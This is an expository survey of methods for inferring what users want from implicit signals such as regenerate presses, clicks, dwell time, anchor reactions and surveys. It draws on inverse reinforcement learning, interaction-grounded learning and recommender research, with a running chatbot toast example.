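Consider a user who presses "regenerate" whenever a toast is too long to fit on the screen, and otherwise keeps it. At least three explanations fit:

| What the user wants | How the user acts | What the chatbot should write |
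|---|---|---|
| Short toasts | Does whatever serves this wish | Short toasts |
| Long toasts | Always does the opposite of what would serve this wish | Long toasts |
| Nothing in particular | Has a fixed habit of pressing when text runs off the screen | Either |

A designer who starts by giving these explanations probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% will still have those probabilities after a million presses, because each explanation predicts every press equally well. Changing the product can settle the choice between funny and solemn toasts, but not this one, because these explanations predict the same behaviour with any version. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make the system's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

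The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they argue that this doesn't help:

1. Any explanation that fits can be turned into a description of the behaviour by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
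2. The habit explanation is just a description of the behaviour plus the statement that the person wants nothing. It is therefore close to the shortest possible.
3. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few more symbols. A sensible explanation and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.
4. The true explanation is probably longer than the habit explanation, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and seems to do so more for chocolate than for wine.

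Armstrong and Mindermann offer the last step as a conjecture. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation takes a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't make simplicity enough to identify the true explanation either.

Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example suggests that a person's reasoning might be better evidence of what they want than their actions alone. Alice has a strong hand, and she calls Bob's confident bet instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that his hand is better. She makes the same call either way, but an observer who could see her reasoning and knew what its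 parts meant could tell which she wanted.

People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Some are easy to accept, such as the assumption that a user who systematically avoids long toasts doesn't want them. The theorem matters more when two explanations are both believable. Someone who smokes every day may enjoy smoking, or may wish to quit and regret every cigarette. In the earlier model of impulsive users, the same nine-item visit could likewise be mostly welcome or nearly half unwanted.

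### The assumptions behind each reply

The usual reply is to assume, as Jeon and colleagues do in their formula, that people are roughly rational and make only random mistakes. This assumption rules out a user who always acts against their own wishes, and it makes the habit explanation unlikely if the habit serves some plausible goal. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. An observer who assumes mistakes are random will interpret a consistent mistake as a preference.

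In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from data instead. All their methods assume a person plans the same way in similar tasks. One also uses tasks where the program knows the person's goal and can study how they pursue it. Another assumes the person is close to rational, so it starts with a model of a perfect planner and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour.

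The researchers simulated 12 kinds of people moving through grids, including short-sighted, impatient and overconfident ones. They measured how much of the possible reward a robot would get if it acted on what each method had inferred:

| Method | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect choices | 67% |
| Assume random mistakes | 80% |
| Learn biases from tasks with known goals | 90% |
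| Learn biases, starting from a perfect planner | 86% |
| Learn biases and goals together from scratch | 3% |

The last method was not given known goals and did not assume that people are nearly rational. Its conclusions about what people wanted were nearly worthless, but it was the best at predicting what they would do. With a perfectly rational person in a new grid, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 62% for the method that had known goals.

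Learning a planner also introduced error, because the neural network that represented it was only approximate. With a perfectly rational person, replacing the network with an exact calculation raised the robot's share of the reward from 87% to 98%. The exact calculation, which assumed perfect choices, also worked well for people with consistent biases, but the robot's share fell to about 9% for some people whose actions were partly random. All the people were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well any of these methods would work on real users.

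A chatbot company could pay testers to obtain a toast of under 100 words, so that their goal is known, and record when they press. It would then have to assume that people press for the same reasons when they write toasts for their own friends. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks, since their biases may differ from one task to another.

A third approach is to model particular human failings. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) includes false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value, and a larger k means more impatience. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so a person would prefer $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so a month in advance the same person would rather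 wait the extra day.

One program uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's wants, beliefs and impatience together. In one test, someone goes out to eat three times, choosing a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the trip to the café, the person takes a long detour that avoids the doughnut shop. The program gave a 59% chance that the person preferred the café, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. A program that assumed consistent choices would infer a preference for doughnuts.

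Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also inferred a preference for the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the true split may be even. Evans and colleagues used human judgments as their standard because people are used to guessing what others want in everyday situations. But this standard includes the judges' own normative assumptions. The method also assumes that its list of failings is adequate, and that a person's real preference is the one they would have if they were not impatient.

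*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that some ordinary biases are also invisible in behaviour. It studies simulated users who learn by trial and error which of several options works best. Suppose that 40% of a chatbot's formal toasts succeed, but a user mistakes half of the failures for successes. That user sees a success rate of 70% and behaves exactly like an unbiased user for whom 70% really do succeed, provided both start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way. An observer who sees just their actions can only guess which user is biased.

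Biechy and colleagues proved that an experiment can reveal confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. The observer makes an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives it up, whereas a biased user who was already confident in it keeps choosing it. The same test can fail to reveal a fixed bias that doesn't depend on beliefs. Nobody has shown whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias. To run this test, a chatbot company would have to give people bad replies on purpose.

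Inferring preferences is also difficult when users are new, because they may not yet know how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer someone's preferences while that person is still learning to act well. It proves that some methods are reliable if the learner improves in particular ways, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

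### Users with different intentions

A log also combines the actions of people who want different things. If half of the users discard long toasts and half discard short ones, a program that fits one reward function to everyone may infer that length doesn't matter, even though it matters to every user.

Babes and colleagues proposed a solution in 2011, which *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) summarizes. Their program sorts sequences of behaviour into groups and infers a reward function for each group. It uses expectation-maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between two steps until the estimates settle. The program first estimates how likely each sequence is to belong to each group, then improves each group's reward function by giving more weight to the sequences that probably belong to it. Suppose two groups are equally common, and a session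 has a 20% chance of occurring if the user wants brevity and a 5% chance if the user wants variety. The program then gives the session an 80% chance of belonging to the brevity group.

Later methods need less information in advance. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers the number of groups from the data and combines a reward component shared by all groups with components specific to each. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) allows a person's intention to change during a session, so each step gets its own probabilities based on the circumstances. This would suit a user who presses "regenerate" twice to explore ideas and a third time because the latest toast names the wrong friend.

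These methods can separate intentions only if the intentions lead to different behaviour. Someone who wants short toasts and someone who presses from habit whenever text runs off the screen would end up in the same group. This doesn't matter if the company only wants to choose a length for future toasts, because short toasts please the first user and the second doesn't mind. But to label the toasts these users discarded, the company needs to tell them apart, because the first user was rejecting the toast and the second wasn't judging it.

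## Using one trusted signal to interpret the others

Far fewer people give a thumbs-down than press "regenerate", but a thumbs-down is easier to interpret. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose satisfied users never give a thumbs-down and 4% of dissatisfied users do. If 1.4% of users who regenerate a toast also give it a thumbs-down, then about 35% of all users who regenerate toasts are dissatisfied, because 1.4% is 35% of 4%. If the figure for factual answers is 2.6%, then 65% of users who regenerate those are dissatisfied. A chatbot company could use this method to estimate how often regenerating reflects dissatisfaction for each kind of request, without asking the users who did it.

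The thumbs-down here is an anchor signal, an action whose meaning a designer knows well enough to use it to interpret other actions. It supplies an assumption about what people want, and the theorem on irrational agents shows that behaviour alone can't supply one. The company also has to know the 4%, and it has to assume that dissatisfied users who press "regenerate" give a thumbs-down as often as dissatisfied users who don't. Someone who has already replaced a bad toast may not bother to rate it, which would make pressing "regenerate" look like a weaker sign of dissatisfaction than it is.

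### A hidden variable for value

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used an anchor to interpret what people did on Twitter (now X). They treated value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values a tweet and 0 otherwise. Social scientists similarly infer political ideology and quality of life, which they can't observe, from things they can. The paper aimed to estimate the probability that V is 1, given everything the user did. A recommender could then maximize this probability instead of a hand-picked mixture of clicks, favourites and replies.

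The researchers applied the method to notifications, such as a message that several people had liked a tweet. A user could open the notification from the phone's home screen or click on it inside the app, and could then reply, retweet, watch a video or linger. Inside the app, the user could also choose "See less often". The researchers used this option as the anchor, assuming that nobody chose it for a tweet they valued. A favourite would have been a poor anchor, because people also favourite tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

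The anchor must meet three conditions for the argument to hold. Whether the user uses it must depend on value, whatever else the user did. It must not influence the other recorded actions, which is a reasonable assumption if it usually comes last. And it must be equally good evidence about value whether or not the user clicked or opened the notification first.

The calculation then works as follows, with illustrative numbers for a million notifications that Twitter's algorithm chose to send:

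1. Estimate how often people click on tweets they don't value. Twitter also sent some notifications at random. The researchers assumed that none of the random ones had value and that half of the chosen ones did. If people click on 4% of the random ones, they should also click on 4% of the 500,000 worthless ones among the chosen million, which makes 20,000 clicks.
2. Estimate how often dissatisfied users choose the anchor. Suppose 400 of the people who clicked then chose "See less often". All 400 must be among the 20,000, so the rate is 2%.
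3. Use this rate to interpret another action. Suppose 10,000 of the people who clicked also replied, and 20 of these chose "See less often". If those 20 are 2% of the dissatisfied repliers, there were 1,000 dissatisfied repliers. The other 9,000 valued the tweet, so the probability of value after a reply is 90%.

If people clicked on 100,000 of the million notifications, 80,000 of those clicks were on valued tweets. A clicked tweet therefore has an 80% chance of being valued, which makes a click weaker evidence of value than a reply. Milli and colleagues proved that only one set of probabilities fits the data if the three conditions hold and the designer has correctly specified which actions affect which others.

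The assumption that half of the chosen notifications had value is arbitrary, but the researchers argue that it matters little because it only rescales the results. In the example, raising it from 50% to 80% moves the probability that a tweet had value from 90% to 96% for replies and from 80% to 92% for clicks, so replies still rank higher. The probabilities are therefore suitable for ranking tweets but not for estimating what share of them people valued. The comparison with random notifications is riskier because, if the algorithm had been trained to get clicks, people might click more on the chosen notifications for reasons unrelated to value.

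### What the Twitter model found

The researchers fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. The table shows the probability of value after some of the actions, along with the results of an earlier version that failed:

| Action | Final model | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Turned off notifications | 0 | 0 |
| Clicked | 0.652 | 0.316 |
| Opened from the home screen | 0.685 | 0.442 |
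| Watched the video | 0.772 | 0.254 |
| Followed a link | 0.836 | 0.320 |
| Replied | 0.932 | 0.570 |
| Favourited | 0.949 | 0.672 |
| Retweeted | 0.956 | 0.720 |
| Lingered for over 20 seconds | 0.991 | 0.296 |
| Quoted | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the earlier version, most actions lowered the estimated probability of value below the starting figure of 0.5. This happened because people often open a tweet to see what it is before they choose "See less often", and the version didn't account for that, so it treated clicking as a sign of dissatisfaction. An even simpler version assumed that the actions were independent of each other once value was known, and it produced impossible negative probabilities for nearly all of them.

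The final model also estimated the probability of value for combinations of actions. When a user spent a long time in the app after opening a notification, the probability was 0.906 if they had opened it from the home screen but only 0.641 if they had clicked on it inside the app, presumably because users already in the app might have stayed anyway.

Milli and colleagues built the model to separate value from engagement, so they didn't evaluate it by whether it increased engagement. Instead, they took five kinds of evidence from a handbook on educational and psychological testing. A designer should check whether the recorded actions cover enough of what "value" means, whether people act for the reasons the model assumes, whether the results fit expectations, whether they agree with outside measures such as surveys, and whether using the model has good consequences. Milli and colleagues checked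 only whether the results fit expectations. The results were plausible, but the researchers had already revised the model because an earlier version gave implausible results, so this is weak evidence that the final version is right.

The figure for replies shows why the other checks matter. The paper notes early on that people may reply to a tweet because it made them angry, yet the model gives replies a 93% probability of indicating value. Angry users who would rather argue than see fewer such tweets would rarely choose "See less often", so the model would count their replies as signs of value. Similarly, the exact 1.000 for quoting probably means that nobody in the data both quoted a tweet and chose "See less often".

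### Learning without a trusted action

Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) asked in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* whether a system could learn what reactions mean without being told what any of them mean. One of their examples is a smart speaker whose owner has a personal way of showing pleasure or annoyance. The speaker responds to a request and observes the owner's reaction, but nobody tells it whether the response was good. Instead of a trusted signal, the method relies on the assumption that responses chosen at random usually fail.

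The system looks for two things at once: a way of choosing responses and a way of scoring reactions. It tries to maximize

(success rate of its choices − success rate of random choices) × (average score after a success − average score after a failure)

The second bracket is 1 if the scoring is perfect and −1 if it is exactly backwards. A system that always fails and reads every reaction backwards therefore gets a positive result, because it multiplies two negative numbers. If one of ten possible responses is right, that system gets (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, while a system that always succeeds and scores correctly gets (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, so the higher result still identifies the better system. With only two possible responses, both would get 0.5, and the result wouldn't distinguish success from failure.

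To test this, the researchers had a program identify handwritten digits. After a correct answer it received a picture of a one, and after a wrong answer a picture of a zero, but it wasn't told what either meant. It reached 82% accuracy, compared with 86% for a program that was told whether each answer was right.

Sorting the reactions into groups would also work for this task, but not in general. It would fail, for example, if there were ten possible worlds. In the first, a correct answer produces a picture of a zero and a wrong answer produces any other digit. In the second, a correct answer produces a one, and so on. A program that guesses at random is right a tenth of the time, so it gets all ten digits equally often in every world. The worlds can be told apart only by how the reactions relate to the program's answers.

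### People who react in their own way

The method needs some assumption about how people express satisfaction. Later researchers have relaxed the original one, as Maghakian and colleagues describe:

| Version | What a reaction may depend on | What this assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2021 | Satisfaction only | Everyone reacts in the same way to everything they like |
| Xie and colleagues, 2022 | Satisfaction and the item shown | Reactions vary between items but not between people |
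| Maghakian and colleagues, 2022 | Satisfaction and the user | Each person has their own habits and applies them to every item |

The third assumption is the most realistic for a recommender, since one listener may skip a song out of boredom while another skips to browse. It can still be wrong, because the same person may react differently to different items. Maghakian and colleagues say the problem becomes intractable if reactions may depend on the user and the item in any way.

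Their method works backwards from a reaction to the item that the system had shown. They call this inverse kinematics, a term from robotics for working out what movement put a robot's arm in its current position. If a user's reaction depends only on their satisfaction, the item can affect the reaction only through satisfaction. Bayes' rule then gives

P(item | reaction) = sum over each state of P(state | reaction) × P(item | state)

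where every probability is for one user, and the states are satisfied and indifferent. For an indifferent user, the last term is

P(item | indifferent) = P(indifferent | item) × P(item) / P(indifferent)

The researchers assume that people are indifferent to more than half of what a system shows at random, so the denominator is more than ½. The first term on the right is at most 1, so the result is less than twice P(item), the item's prior probability. If a reaction makes an item more than twice as likely as before, the user can't have been indifferent.

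For example, suppose a chatbot picks one of ten styles of toast at random, so each has a prior of 10%. One user likes only short, funny toasts and closes the chat immediately whenever they get one. After such an exit, the probability that the toast was short and funny is 100%, above the 20% threshold. After any other reaction, each of the other nine styles has a probability of about 11%. The system can conclude that this user leaves when satisfied, although another user might leave in disgust.

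The system assumes that satisfaction is rare, and it can misread reactions when that assumption is false. If the user liked six of the ten styles, each of the six would have a probability of only 17% after a quick exit, and the system would ignore the exit. The four styles they didn't like would each have a probability of 25% after some other reaction, and the system would mistake that reaction for satisfaction. The assumption fits video platforms, where most people probably ignore most of the videos they could be shown, but it doesn't fit a good chatbot, which satisfies its users much of the time.

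The derivation also assumes that each reaction reveals the user's state perfectly. An action can then mean different things for different users, but not for the same user in the same circumstances. A user who sometimes regenerates a bad toast and sometimes regenerates a good one to compare it with another would violate this assumption.

### Why two states are not enough

With only two states, the system interprets every strong reaction as satisfaction. But people also actively dislike only a few items. If the user in the example hated limericks and pressed "regenerate" only when they got one, the probability that the output was a limerick would rise from 10% to 100% after a press. The system would conclude that the user loved limericks and write more of them.

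Maghakian and colleagues therefore added a third state, so that a user could be satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied. The twice-the-prior rule detects that a user wasn't indifferent, and an anchor separates satisfied users from dissatisfied ones. The anchor is a reaction, such as a dislike, that satisfied users never give and at least some dissatisfied users do. If one in five dissatisfied users gives a dislike, each dislike scores −5. The other four react strongly without giving a dislike, and each of their reactions scores +1. The five scores add up to −1, so the system still learns to avoid what these users were shown.

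A simulation supported this. Dissatisfied users skipped 80% of the time and gave a dislike 20% of the time. The two-state version alternated between pleasing users and annoying them, while the three-state version quickly learned to please them. Making dislikes rarer slowed its learning but didn't prevent it. However, each reaction came from only one state, so the simulated skips had none of the ambiguity of real ones. In another simulation, half of 100 users used words in the opposite sense from the other half, and a two-state version correctly separated the two groups.

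### The news test and the production data

The researchers also simulated readers of five news outlets on Facebook, using posts from May to November 2016. They compared the three-state method with two policies modelled on Facebook's own. The first maximized emoji reactions other than "like". From 2017, Facebook's ranking algorithm gave such reactions five times the weight of a like, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. The second maximized comments, which Facebook later promoted to encourage "meaningful social interactions".

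Only the three-state method consistently showed posts that readers enjoyed. The comment policy worked well for CBS readers but increased dissatisfaction among readers of ABC, Fox News and *The New York Times*. The emoji policy did badly with CBS and CNN readers, who used many of the emojis to express dissatisfaction. But these readers were simulated, and the researchers had partly used reactions to the posts to estimate which ones satisfied them. The test therefore shows that a single reward can suit some groups and fail others, but not how often real readers enjoyed what they saw.

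The best evidence comes from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users, who could click, like, dislike or do nothing. Its existing system used a reward that engineers had designed by hand. The table shows how often each kind of feedback occurred relative to that system, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states | 1.07 (1.00–1.15) | 1.03 (0.99–1.05) | 1.07 (0.75–1.27) |
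| Two states | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) | 0.95 (0.91–0.99) | 1.34 (1.14–1.56) |

The two-state method raised dislikes by about a third, as the theory predicts. The three-state method showed no clear difference from the engineers' hand-made reward, since all its intervals include 1. The paper calls the three-state method and the hand-made reward equivalent in one place and claims an improvement in another, but the data support only the first description. The three-state method could still save work by matching the hand-made reward without the engineers' trial and error.

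In a second comparison, using data from different dates, dislikes under the three-state method were 0.92 times the baseline. The paper describes this baseline as a policy trained on clicks, but it also lists a click-trained policy separately, with dislikes at 1.31 times the baseline, so the baseline may have been something else. Either way, the three-state method produced fewer dislikes than training on clicks.

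### What has followed

Maghakian and colleagues had no proof that their method would work. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, gave the first guarantee for users who react in their own ways. The system estimates the probabilities from limited data, and a tiny error near the fixed threshold can change the inferred reward from 0 to 1. They replaced this jump with a gradual slope. The new estimate never exceeds the true reward and, given the correct probabilities, equals it for the best item, so maximizing the estimate still leads to the best item.

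The guarantee limits regret, the total reward a system loses by not making the best choices from the start. Apart from smaller factors, regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of interactions. When T rises a thousandfold, the limit on the average loss per interaction therefore falls to about a tenth of its previous value.

In a digit test where the meaning of the feedback depended on the picture, the gradual slope raised accuracy from 89.4% to 90.3% for the better of two algorithms, a small gain compared with the variation between the four runs. The researchers also tested the method on 20,000 questions that people had asked chatbots. For each question, the system chose from one good answer and four bad ones, then read a comment from a simulated user. It learned to choose better answers, but a language model had written the comments after being told whether the user was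 satisfied, and the four bad answers guaranteed that random choices would usually fail.

The method has since been extended to whole conversations, where a chatbot might ask about the guests before writing the toast and get a reaction only at the end. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves the first guarantee for this setting. Regret over T conversations grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so reducing the bound on average regret to a tenth takes ten thousand times as many conversations. The method needs the extra data to learn how to reach each possible end of a conversation often enough to interpret the reactions there.

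Some conversations reach a point where nothing the chatbot does matters, for instance after a generic "I don't know". The designer can't tell from reactions how good or bad this outcome is, and so has to assign it a value, such as 0. In a test on about 3,700 restaurant and cinema booking dialogues, the system learned to ask a useful question and then make the right booking, reaching an average reward of 0.95 out of 1. Zhang and colleagues also mention 2025 work on feedback in ordinary language, whose guarantee requires a reliable way to verify the signal.

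### Surveys as the trusted signal

Large platforms have recently used survey answers as the trusted signal. They ask a few people about what they have just seen, train a model to predict the answers from behaviour, and apply the model to everyone else. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which randomly chosen viewers rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. Measured against the answers, Facebook's earlier rules for detecting interests had a precision of 48.3% (the share of identified matches that were correct) and a recall of 45.4% (the share of true matches that were found). A model trained on the answers raised precision to 63.2% and recall to 66.1%.

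The model's inputs include the ranking system's existing predictions of what a user will do, and the model learns from the survey how these predictions relate to interest. In a live test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. However, more than a third of the matches the new model identifies are wrong by the survey's standard.

Few people answer such surveys. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of views and that under 2% of those questionnaires get a click, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low engagement with a news service's weekly surveys, even though the surveys' designers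 had cut each topic to a single question.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Take 1,000 presses of "regenerate" on birthday toasts, of which 350 come from dissatisfied users, and suppose that 30% of the dissatisfied users answer a survey but only 10% of the others do. The company gets 105 answers from dissatisfied users and 65 from the rest, so it would put dissatisfaction at 62% instead of 35%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

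A common correction is to give more weight to answers from groups that seldom respond. *Retentive Relevance*, a study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, weighted answers using people's age, region, time on the platform and level of activity. This helps if light users answer less often than heavy users. It wouldn't fix the toast survey if the two groups of users differed only in how annoyed they were.

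The timing of a survey also determines which actions it can explain. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, so the answers can't show what most very quick skips mean. The survey in *Retentive Relevance* appeared at random, whether the viewer had watched the video or skipped it.

Designers also have to choose which question to ask. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three, asking whether people were likely to return for similar posts, whether a video matched their interests, and whether it was worth their time. Each question received roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers from 18 countries. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.58 with answers about interests and 0.63 with answers about time, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The questions therefore measure related but different things.

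Only the question about returning clearly improved predictions of whether people came back the next day, raising accuracy from 78% to 83%. That makes it useful to a company that wants people to return. But the model of impulsive users shows that people can return to something they would rather use less, so the other two questions may measure satisfaction better.

Both companies allow for uncertainty. Kuaishou offers "Uncertain" as an answer so that people don't have to guess. Bakhshi and colleagues predicted the chance that a viewer would want to return for more videos like a given one. They moved the video up the ranking only if that chance was above 76%, down only if it was below 38%, and otherwise left its ranking unchanged. During a 14-day test, reports of bad content and "not interested" responses fell, and use of the platform rose very slightly.

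Platforms also need to check that the survey measures what they think it does. Li and colleagues at Kuaishou found that people who said they were satisfied with a video also engaged with it more than they usually did, and took this as evidence that the survey was valid. This agreement shows that the answers aren't random, but the survey is meant to correct what engagement gets wrong, so the cases that matter most are those where the two disagree.

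### When the trusted signal is ambiguous

The Facebook news test used the "angry" reaction as its anchor, which works only if readers never react angrily to a post they are glad to have seen. But someone who presses "angry" under a report of police corruption may be angry about the corruption and grateful for the report. *Facebook's news feed and the tyranny of 'positive' content* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) noted that Facebook's newly introduced reactions made it easier to respond to sad or outrageous posts.

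Such a mistake also distorts the meaning of other actions. Suppose 50,000 people read some news posts and 10,000 are dissatisfied. Of the dissatisfied readers, 400 react angrily. So do 400 of the satisfied ones, who are angry about the events. Now take the 5,000 readers who share a post, of whom only 500 are dissatisfied. People often share news that outrages them, so 200 of the sharers react angrily, 180 of them about the events. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

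A designer who assumes that every angry reaction comes from a dissatisfied reader will divide the 800 angry reactions by the 10,000 dissatisfied readers and calculate that 8% of dissatisfied readers react angrily. Because 4% of sharers react angrily, the designer will then conclude that half of sharers are dissatisfied, when the correct figure is 10%. A recommender trained on this estimate would show people less of the news they most want to share.

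A designer can know how ambiguous the anchor is and still draw the wrong conclusion. The argument of Milli and colleagues works for any known probability that a user who gives the anchor signal values the item, not only for a probability of 0. A designer who learned that half of the angry reactions came from satisfied readers could calculate that 4% of dissatisfied readers and 1% of satisfied readers react angrily. But sharers also react angrily 4% of the time, so the designer would now conclude that every sharer was dissatisfied. The corrected calculation is worse because it still assumes that satisfied readers who share are no more likely to react angrily than satisfied readers who don't.

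A platform could detect this error by asking a random sample of sharers whether they were glad to have seen the post. If 90% said yes, the designer would know that "angry" was the wrong anchor for news.

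## Using context and what the user does next

Most users do something else after pressing "regenerate", and the next action may be better evidence of their motive than the press was. Suppose the user reads the second toast, goes back to the first and copies it. Someone who thought the first toast missed the request would hardly ever do this, whereas someone who wanted to compare versions often would. Bayes' rule works as before, except that the probabilities after the press now serve as the priors. The chances of copying are illustrative, and they assume an app that keeps both versions:

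| State of the user | After the press | Chance of copying the first toast | After the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply missed the request | 17.5% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Style was wrong | 17.5% | 10% | 8.0% |
| Wants another version | 52.4% | 35% | 83.7% |
| Reply didn't display | 9.3% | 5% | 2.1% |
| Content with the toast | 3.4% | 30% | 4.6% |

The chance that the user wanted another version rises from 52% to 84%, and the chance that the toast was at fault, in content or style, falls from 35% to under 10%. A company that labelled the toast a failure at the moment of the press should now withdraw the label. (The 5% for toasts that didn't display allows for those that seemed to hang and appeared later.)

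Not copying the first toast is weaker evidence. With these numbers, only about 22% of the people who press later copy the first toast. Among the rest, the chance that they pressed because something was wrong with it rises only from 35% to 42%, because people who wanted to compare versions often choose the second one.

The probabilities of copying have to be those for users who have already pressed the button, because one user's actions tend to be correlated. Suppose the user clicks "copy" twice because they aren't sure the first click worked. A system that treats the second click as independent evidence will raise the probability that they wanted another version from 84% to 93%, even though the second click adds no information about what they wanted.

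### Time spent

Search engines have long used dwell time, the time a user spends on a page after clicking on it, to judge whether the click was successful. For an early study, *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, Fox, Karnawat and colleagues (2005) built a browser that recorded what people did at work and asked them to rate pages and whole searches. They best predicted the ratings of single pages by combining clicks, the time spent on the results page and how the user left the clicked page.

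Search researchers often used a simpler rule from the same study that counts a click as satisfied if the user stays on the page for at least 30 seconds. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives two cases where the rule fails. One searcher spent 55 seconds on a difficult page about abdominal aortic aneurysms, but judges rated the click as unsatisfied. Another found out in 19 seconds what to serve with chicken parmesan, but the rule would not count that click as satisfied.

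To improve on the rule, Kim and colleagues took clicks from ten days of a search engine's logs. Two judges looked at each query, the queries before and after it, and the page, then estimated how satisfied the searcher had been. A third judge settled disagreements. The judges considered 83% of the clicks satisfied, so the researchers discarded most of those to get a test set of 3,204 clicks, half satisfied and half unsatisfied.

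They also needed to know how long people usually stay on different kinds of page, so they used another 91,000 clicks and assumed that a searcher who rephrased the query after a click was dissatisfied. They grouped the clicks by topic, type of query and reading level, and estimated the distribution of dwell times in each group separately for satisfied and dissatisfied clicks. These distributions provide likelihoods like those in the toast example.

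| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dwell time alone | 57% |
| Features of the query and page, without dwell time | 74% |
| Both | 74% |
| Both, with dwell time compared to what is usual for such pages | 81% |

Dwell time alone was little better than guessing, which would have been right half the time. It helped once the model took into account what a normal visit to that kind of page looked like. But the judges weren't the searchers, so page features may partly predict a judge's opinion of the page rather than how the searcher felt.

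The study also shows that a cut-off can mislead. A click was more likely to be satisfied than dissatisfied only after about 160 seconds on the easiest pages and more than 200 on the hardest. These figures are far above 30 seconds partly because the data contained equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks. If 83% of clicks are satisfied, as the judges thought, a click is probably satisfied even when its dwell time is four times as common among dissatisfied clicks as among satisfied ones. A search engine that adopted the 160-second cut-off would therefore reject many good results.

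Differences between people matter as well as differences between pages. *Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction* found that satisfied searchers behave differently from one another, and that models fitted to individuals or groups predicted satisfaction better than one model for everyone. Video services have had similar trouble with watch time, and Meta now supplements it on Facebook Reels with its model trained on survey responses.

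Long pauses are also ambiguous in the toast example. A user who presses "regenerate" after three minutes may have read the toast carefully or taken a phone call.

### Combining several actions

Other actions can help explain a pause or a missing click. In *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering*, Shou, Bo and colleagues (2020) studied the boxes where search engines show a direct answer above the ordinary results. Users who find what they need in the box often don't click, as in good abandonment, so a click can be a sign that the answer failed. In one example, a user asks for an adult's normal body temperature, gets a passage about children and clicks through to the source to look for the right figure.

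The researchers collected 18,000 pairs of questions and answers, each of which the search engine had displayed about 50 times, and had three people judge each answer. For more than two thirds of the good answers, nobody had clicked on the source at all. A model that used only the click rate was right 54% of the time. The best model that combined 14 measures of behaviour was right 68% of the time. A simpler one was right 63% of the time, and the patterns it relied on are easy to understand:

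| What users did | What it suggested about the answer |
|---|---|
| Stayed on the results page for a while and clicked nothing | Good |
| Ignored the answer's source and clicked other results | Poor |
| Clicked only the answer's source, after a long look at the page | Good, but cut short by the box |
| Clicked no results but often chose a related search | Poor |

These measures average over many people, which removes much of the noise from individual habits. That makes them useful for judging an answer that many people see, but a chatbot usually writes a new toast for each user and can judge it only by that person's behaviour.

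### What the user came to do

The same action can be a good or bad sign, depending on the task. *User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations* (Lalmas and Mehrotra, 2021) describes a 2019 study of Spotify's homepage, where scrolling may mean that someone can't find the music they want to hear now, or that they are enjoying browsing.

The researchers interviewed users, ran a survey in the app and looked for clusters in the data to identify eight intents, such as getting to saved music quickly, exploring an artist or playing something in the background. Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke (2023), in *Intent-Satisfaction Modeling*, add that the researchers conducted twelve interviews and sent the survey to a sample of 3 million iPhone users in the United States, with a response rate of 4.5%. The survey produced about 200,000 judgments of intent and satisfaction from 116,000 people.

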